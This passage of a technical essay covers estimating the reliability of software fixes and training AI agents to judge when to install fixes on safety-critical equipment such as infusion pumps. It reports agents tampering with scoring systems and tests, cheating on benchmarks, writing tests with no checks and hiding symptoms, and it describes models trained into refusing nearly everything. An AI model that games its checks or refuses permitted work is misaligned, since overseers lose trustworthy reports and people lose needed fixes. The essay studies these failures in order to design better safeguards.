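|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If an assessor has a 10% doubt about the change and runs no tests, a system previously judged very reliable might fail on one occasion in nine. A few tests without a failure restore most of the lost confidence by ruling out the possibility that the new version nearly always fails. But no amount of testing lowers the estimated failure probability below 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs about the old version don't support a lower estimate. A lower estimate would require some reason to think the old version might have had no faults.

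Salako and colleagues write that confidence in a bug fix is limited by how often similar fixes have made a system less reliable. If an agent can reliably pick out a group of fixes of which only 1% make the system less reliable, an assessor can start from the right-hand column instead of the left.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against treating the old version's likely failure rates as a cautious starting point for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new version is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old version is equally likely to fail 1 time in 10 or 1 time in a million. After 100 clean tests, an assessor who used those odds for the new version would almost rule out the higher rate and expect about 4 failures in a million. But the change may have reduced the higher rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 will usually pass 100 tests, so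 the correct expectation would then be about 475 failures in a million, roughly 130 times higher.

A longer past record doesn't always help either. Salako and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that a company has tested in one city and wants to use in another. Miles without a fatal accident in the first city reduced the distance the car had to drive safely in the second, but only up to about 500 million miles. Beyond that, more miles increased that distance because, under the assumptions used, a car that was excellent in the first city could still be terrible in the second. The same calculation applies when the software changes instead of the city. An operator would therefore need separate evidence that a fix hasn't ruined a good system, such as a proof that the fix can't affect the brakes.

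*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends these methods to a self-driving car whose safety record comes from autumn and winter but which will now drive in spring and summer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a method by Bishop and colleagues that connects this kind of calculation to staged rollout. The operator starts with little exposure, cautiously estimates how long the system will run without failing, and increases exposure as evidence accumulates. A hospital could use the same approach to decide when to move a fix from 10 pumps to 50, instead of waiting an arbitrary three days.

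## Training an agent to judge when to apply a fix

To improve an agent's judgement, a developer needs past fixes with known outcomes and a reward that favours the right choice. The closest experiments trained models to repair ordinary open-source software or to answer quiz questions, so their results are only a rough guide to what would work for a hospital or a power grid.

### Labels from past fixes

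Developers can label a past fix as bad on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence that a fix was bad | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reverted it | Faults that developers repaired with another change instead; some reverts also have nothing to do with a fault | Usually short, because people revert what they notice quickly |
| A later fix corrected it | Faults that nobody found, or that nobody linked to the first fix | Typically 33 days in the 682 open-source projects, and often far longer |
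| An incident report blamed it | Faults that have not hurt anyone yet, and harm that nobody traced to software | Days to years |
| Somebody planted the regression | Mistakes unlike the planted ones | None |

Recent fixes distort training because many of their faults have not been found yet. If the bedside-monitor company started using a new AI model last month, nearly all of that model's fixes will look good, and an agent trained on them will learn to trust that model. Waiting six months before labelling a fix as good would avoid this, but then the agent would learn nothing about the newest model.

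An engineer can plant a regression in a correct fix, for example by changing `<=` to `<`, and know immediately that the altered fix is bad. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write tests that catch such faults. Its tests rejected 91% of planted faults of the kinds used in training and 84% of other planted kinds, but only 74% of the wrong repairs that other AI systems had produced naturally. A manufacturer that checked its agent only on the kinds of planted faults used in training would expect it to miss 9% of bad fixes, but it could miss 26%.

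#### Fixes the agent refused

If an agent refuses a fix, nobody learns whether the refusal was right. Suppose it refuses most fixes that change timing code and installs only the few that look safest. An agent retrained on the results of those few may learn to treat timing fixes in general as safe. If the original agent had refused every timing fix, the records would contain no results to show whether it was overestimating their risk.

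The manufacturer can reduce this bias by choosing 20 of the 200 refused fixes at random and running them on a simulator or spare pumps. If 2 of the 20 cause regressions, then about 20 of the 200 would have done so. The estimated regression rate for all 1,000 fixes would then be 3.6%, and about 180 of the refusals would have been unnecessary. With so small a sample, the true share of bad fixes among the refusals could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A simulator would also miss any faults it can't reproduce.

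Replaying fixes from before the agent was deployed also helps if people installed nearly all of them, because the records then include outcomes for fixes the agent would have refused.

### Setting the reward

A simple reward gives +1 for applying a good fix, 0 for abstaining, and −k for applying a fix that causes a regression. If `p` is the chance that the fix is good, applying it pays when:

```text
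p × 1 - (1 - p) × k  >  0      so      p > k / (k + 1)
```

If the agent earns +1 for a correct fix, 0 for holding back and −k for a wrong fix, it should apply a fix only when it is more than 90% sure the fix is correct if k is 9, and more than 99% sure if k is 99. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common choice of +1, 0 and −1 sets the threshold at 50%, which is far too low for an infusion pump.

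The decision rule gives a value for k. Installing the well-tested pump fix prevented 9 units of expected harm, and a regression from it caused 118 units of harm on average (8.26 / 0.07). A fix that causes a regression therefore does 109 units of net harm, about 12 times the harm prevented by a fix that doesn't. With k at 12, the threshold is about 92%, which the fix narrowly passes with its 93% chance of causing no regression.

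The right k depends on both the equipment and the danger of waiting. If the chance of harm from an attack rises from 1% to 10%, a good installation is worth 90 units and k falls to about 0.3. For an ordinary bug that appears once in 5,000 years, k is about 8,000. A regulator or manufacturer that chose one k for all medical devices would get many decisions wrong. Serious and minor regressions also need separate penalties, about 110 and 1.2 in this example, or the agent will learn to avoid a misplaced menu item as strongly as a wrong dose.

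Training one agent and stating the penalty in its instructions has worked badly so far. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. A model trained with varying penalties in its instructions responded to them only weakly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, similarly found that raising the required confidence from 65% to 85% lowered their trained models' answer rate by only about 2 percentage points.

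#### Charging for delay

A reward of 0 for abstaining can fail to account for the harm of waiting. If every good fix gets the same +1, an agent has no reason to treat a flaw under attack differently from a harmless one. The developer can subtract `d` from the reward for each abstention, which lowers the threshold for applying a fix to (k − d) / (k + 1). With k = 9, setting d to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 90% to 85%, and setting it to 2 lowers the threshold to 70%. If d were as large as k, the agent would get a higher expected reward from applying a fix that was almost certain to fail than from abstaining.

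In question answering, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. *TIAR* calculates that reward from what the model gives up by not answering. For fixes, the penalty for abstaining should depend on what happens next. It should be larger if the person who receives the fix will reach it in 45 days than if they will look this afternoon, and smaller if the pump is isolated in the meantime.

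The developer must not penalize the same delay twice. In the pump calculation, the 9 units awarded for a good fix represent the harm that waiting would allow, so an agent that abstains already forgoes them. A separate penalty for delay makes sense only when the reward for a good fix ignores urgency.

### When the agent stops acting

Large penalties can teach an agent to refuse everything. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles using this kind of reward. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With the penalty k between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model refused most hard puzzles but few easy ones. With k at 10, it briefly refused 97% of the easy puzzles before recovering, and with k at 20 it stopped answering altogether.

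Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens. Reinforcement learning lets a model make many attempts and shifts it towards those that earned more reward. Developers usually add a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. If `a` is the chance that the model answers, both forces contain the same factor:

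```text
push from the reward              =  a(1 - a) × expected gain from answering
pull towards original behaviour   =  a(1 - a) × strength × distance from it
```

The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so at that point neither force can do much to make it answer more often.

In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, the model's typical chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, even though it still got these questions right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse because a model that never answers never loses points, so a developer watching only average reward would see an improvement. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed and needed more than 6,000 steps to recover.

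The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average and caution learned on hard questions spreads to easy ones. An agent for safety-critical fixes would easily meet the first condition, because with k at 99, applying every fix loses points unless at least 99% of the fixes are good. The best agents in PatchBench solved about 60% of tasks.

Many training methods can also cancel the penalty because they compare a group of attempts at the same task and rescale the rewards by how much those rewards vary. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight applies the fix and the other seven abstain. After rescaling, the one attempt scores +2.65 if the fix was good and −2.65 if it was bad, whether k is 1 or 99. The threshold for applying a fix in such groups is therefore 50%, even if the developer set k to 99 to make it 99%.

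#### Asking for a probability instead

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and applying a threshold only when people use it. The reward for confidence `c` is:

```text
α × Y + 1 - (Y - c)²      where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one
```

The squared term is the Brier score again, which gives the highest reward when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Setting α above 1 removes that incentive, which stops an agent from writing hopeless patches and correctly labelling them as hopeless.

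With this reward, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether a probability that the model writes out would work as well. Mohamadi and colleagues also found some evidence against the approach. On mathematics problems, whenever errors carried a penalty, models trained to abstain scored higher than models trained to state their confidence.

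Even if the two methods perform equally well, a probability is more practical for fixes because a hospital could require 92% confidence to fix one pump and 99% to fix another without retraining the agent.

#### Too many old tests

A reward for passing tests can cause the same excess of caution. Suppose a project has 98 tests of existing behaviour and 2 that check the requested repair, and the reward is the share that pass. A perfect repair raises the share from 98% to 100%, but a mistake in a function with 20 tests can lower it by 20 points, so the agent may learn to do nothing.

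In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,455 repair tasks from the R2E-Gym collection. Under a simple reward, the average penalty for a regression was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. More than half of the positive feedback went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, and performance soon collapsed.

The CodeLift method groups tests that the same patches fail, so 20 tests of one function may count only once. It ignores tests that every patch passes and gives more weight to those that few pass. It also scores the code at points where the agent stopped to test it, so a useful early edit still earns credit if a later one breaks something. This lowered the ratio of penalty to reward to 1.08. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 26.0% of tasks on the first attempt before training, 34.6% after training with an all-or-nothing reward, and 38.3% with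 CodeLift.

A ratio near 1 is sensible when an agent is learning to write repairs, because it has to risk mistakes in a sandbox to improve. The same ratio would be reckless for deciding when to install repairs on pumps, where k was 12 even for an average regression. It therefore makes sense to train the two skills with different rewards.

### When the agent misses or hides regressions

A penalty applies only to regressions that somebody detects. If the checks find a share `c` of them, the rest earn +1 like good fixes, and the agent gains by applying any fix whose chance of a regression is below:

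```text
1 / (c × (k + 1))
```

When k is 99 and the checks catch every regression, the limit is 1%. If the checks catch only one regression in ten, the limit rises to 10%, the same as for k = 9. Raising k to compensate wouldn't help with regressions that the checks can never detect, such as the pump rejecting a rate of 0.5 ml per hour when no test uses a fractional rate.

An agent that writes its own tests may leave out the checks that would expose a bad fix. Mohsin and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose typical test before training contained no assertions, the statements that check whether a result is correct. Such a test cannot reject a fix that runs without crashing. If the agent were rewarded for passing it, training would not teach the agent to write a better one.

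Mohsin and colleagues rewarded the agent for finding faults instead. They trained it on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on 270 others:

1. The agent writes a fix and a test.
2. The training system plants faults in the fix, using both set alterations and a second AI model. It keeps the versions that fail the official tests.
3. The agent earns more for each faulty version that its test rejects. It loses 0.5 if the test accepts a wrong fix of its own and 0.25 if it rejects a correct one.
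4. A correct fix still earns more than any amount of good testing.

The share of wrong fixes that the agent's tests accepted fell from 30.0% to 12.6%, compared with a fall to 22% when training rewarded only correct fixes. The share of correct fixes they accepted rose from 68% to 80%. The agent also solved 43.0% of the held-out issues on its first attempt, up from 31.9%. Still, only 41.7% of the fixes that passed its tests were correct, which is much too low for an agent to approve its own work. The rate was probably low because most of the candidate fixes were wrong.

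Some agents go further and interfere with the checks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed training runs and found tampering with the scoring system in 8% of attempts and with the tests in 4%. These attempts passed less often than average. Attempts in which the agent looked up an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. After the team began filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring the agent's behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and honest solutions rose from 40% to 61%.

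#### False lessons from weak tests

Le and colleagues warn that a patch that merely silences a test teaches a model the wrong lesson when developers use it as training data. About a third of the crash-stopping fixes that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in their study only hid the symptom, and training a new model on those would teach it that hiding a symptom counts as a repair.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct fix. The scoring program marked a correct repair of the Fiber web framework as a failure because of a conflict over a test file, and training on that score would discourage the agent from writing tests.

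The reward should therefore depend on checks that the agent can't influence. A reasonable sequence for a security fix would be:

1. Copy the agent's changes into a clean version of the project and restore the official tests. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a training system that does this, and that discards runs in which the test machine failed instead of counting them against the agent.
2. Run many inputs that trigger the same flaw, including some the agent has never seen.
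3. Run all the earlier tests and, where one exists, the maintainers' hidden test for this repair.
4. Compare the old and new programs on valid inputs, and have a person examine any differences.

The first three checks can decide the reward automatically. The fourth shouldn't, because such a comparison flagged 18% of correct patches in the DeepDiff experiment, and penalizing that many good fixes would make the agent reluctant to apply them. Approval by another AI model is also a poor basis for a reward, because such reviewers performed close to chance in Cuadron and Gupta's tests.

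The reward in *Li²SAO* is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a harmless failure and a dangerous regression get the same score. That may be enough to teach an agent repair, but teaching it when not to apply a fix requires scoring the regression lower than the harmless failure.

### Trained judgement or a separate gate

A developer can let the agent that wrote a fix decide when to apply it, or give that decision to a separate risk model, a fixed rule or a person.

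Google's *Abstain and Validate* tested separate gates built from models prompted but not trained for the job. Gemini 2.0 Flash screened the bug reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described what a correct fix should do and judged the finished patch against that description. Without the gates, 11% of single attempts at 174 bugs succeeded. The strictest settings raised the success rate to 53% but left patches for only 12 bugs.

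The first gate let through 16.5% of the bugs that the agent couldn't fix, which implies that it discarded about 30 of the 47 that the agent could fix. The success rates alone had seemed consistent with a loss of only 13. The second gate did not help with data races, a kind of concurrency bug. The researchers suspect that it approved patches that stopped the race by adding a lock but caused other problems.

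Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and 2,000 trivia questions to compare training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to accept or reject its answers. Compared with a simple confidence filter, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. The results were too inconsistent to show that any way of training the answering model helped. The selectors took less than two hours to train and the answering models nearly 24, though the two methods used different amounts of data. On a second set of questions, the selector still scored worse than never answering. A gate that decides when to apply a fix could fail in the same way if it were trained on one manufacturer's pumps and used on another's.

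The agent's own judgement is well informed, because it has read the code, run the program and seen which earlier attempts failed. It can also drop a bad fix before anyone spends time on it. But its judgement can change whenever the developer retrains it, which makes its past record a less reliable guide.

A manufacturer can test a separate risk model on its own and keep it unchanged when replacing the agent. Mohsin and colleagues found that their trained checker helped even when the untrained model wrote the fixes, raising the share of issues solved from 31.9% to 36.5%. However, a risk model's quality depends on its training labels. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a separate model trained on more than 400,000 attempts, labelled by whether they passed the tests for the target bug. A patch that fixed the bug but broke something else could therefore be labelled a success.

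A fixed rule, such as "no automatic changes to dosing code", will delay some good fixes, and it won't stop a change to the display that slows the dosing task. But an auditor can read the rule, and neither a persuasive explanation from an agent nor retraining the agent can change it. A human reviewer can also ask about things the rule doesn't cover, such as whether the pump has to serve premature babies, but in the earlier example five people could check only 400 fixes a month.

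Combining gates helps only if they miss different bad fixes. Three gates that each let through 20% of bad fixes would together let through 0.8% if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same ones. An agent and a risk model trained on the same labels are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

When one error could kill someone, a learned model shouldn't be able to approve a fix alone. The most cautious model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on mathematics still got about 4% of its answers wrong, while the pump fix was no longer worthwhile if its rate of serious regressions exceeded 0.77%. Showing that an agent stays below that rate would take about 390 approved fixes without a serious regression, and the count would restart after any retraining that changed the agent's judgement.

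In safety-critical systems, a fixed rule should determine which fixes need human review. A risk model should be able to block a fix or send it for review, but not exempt it from review. The agent's trained judgement is still useful because it reduces the number of bad fixes that reach reviewers. Even when a spelling correction skips human review, something other than the agent needs to confirm that it changed only the spelling.
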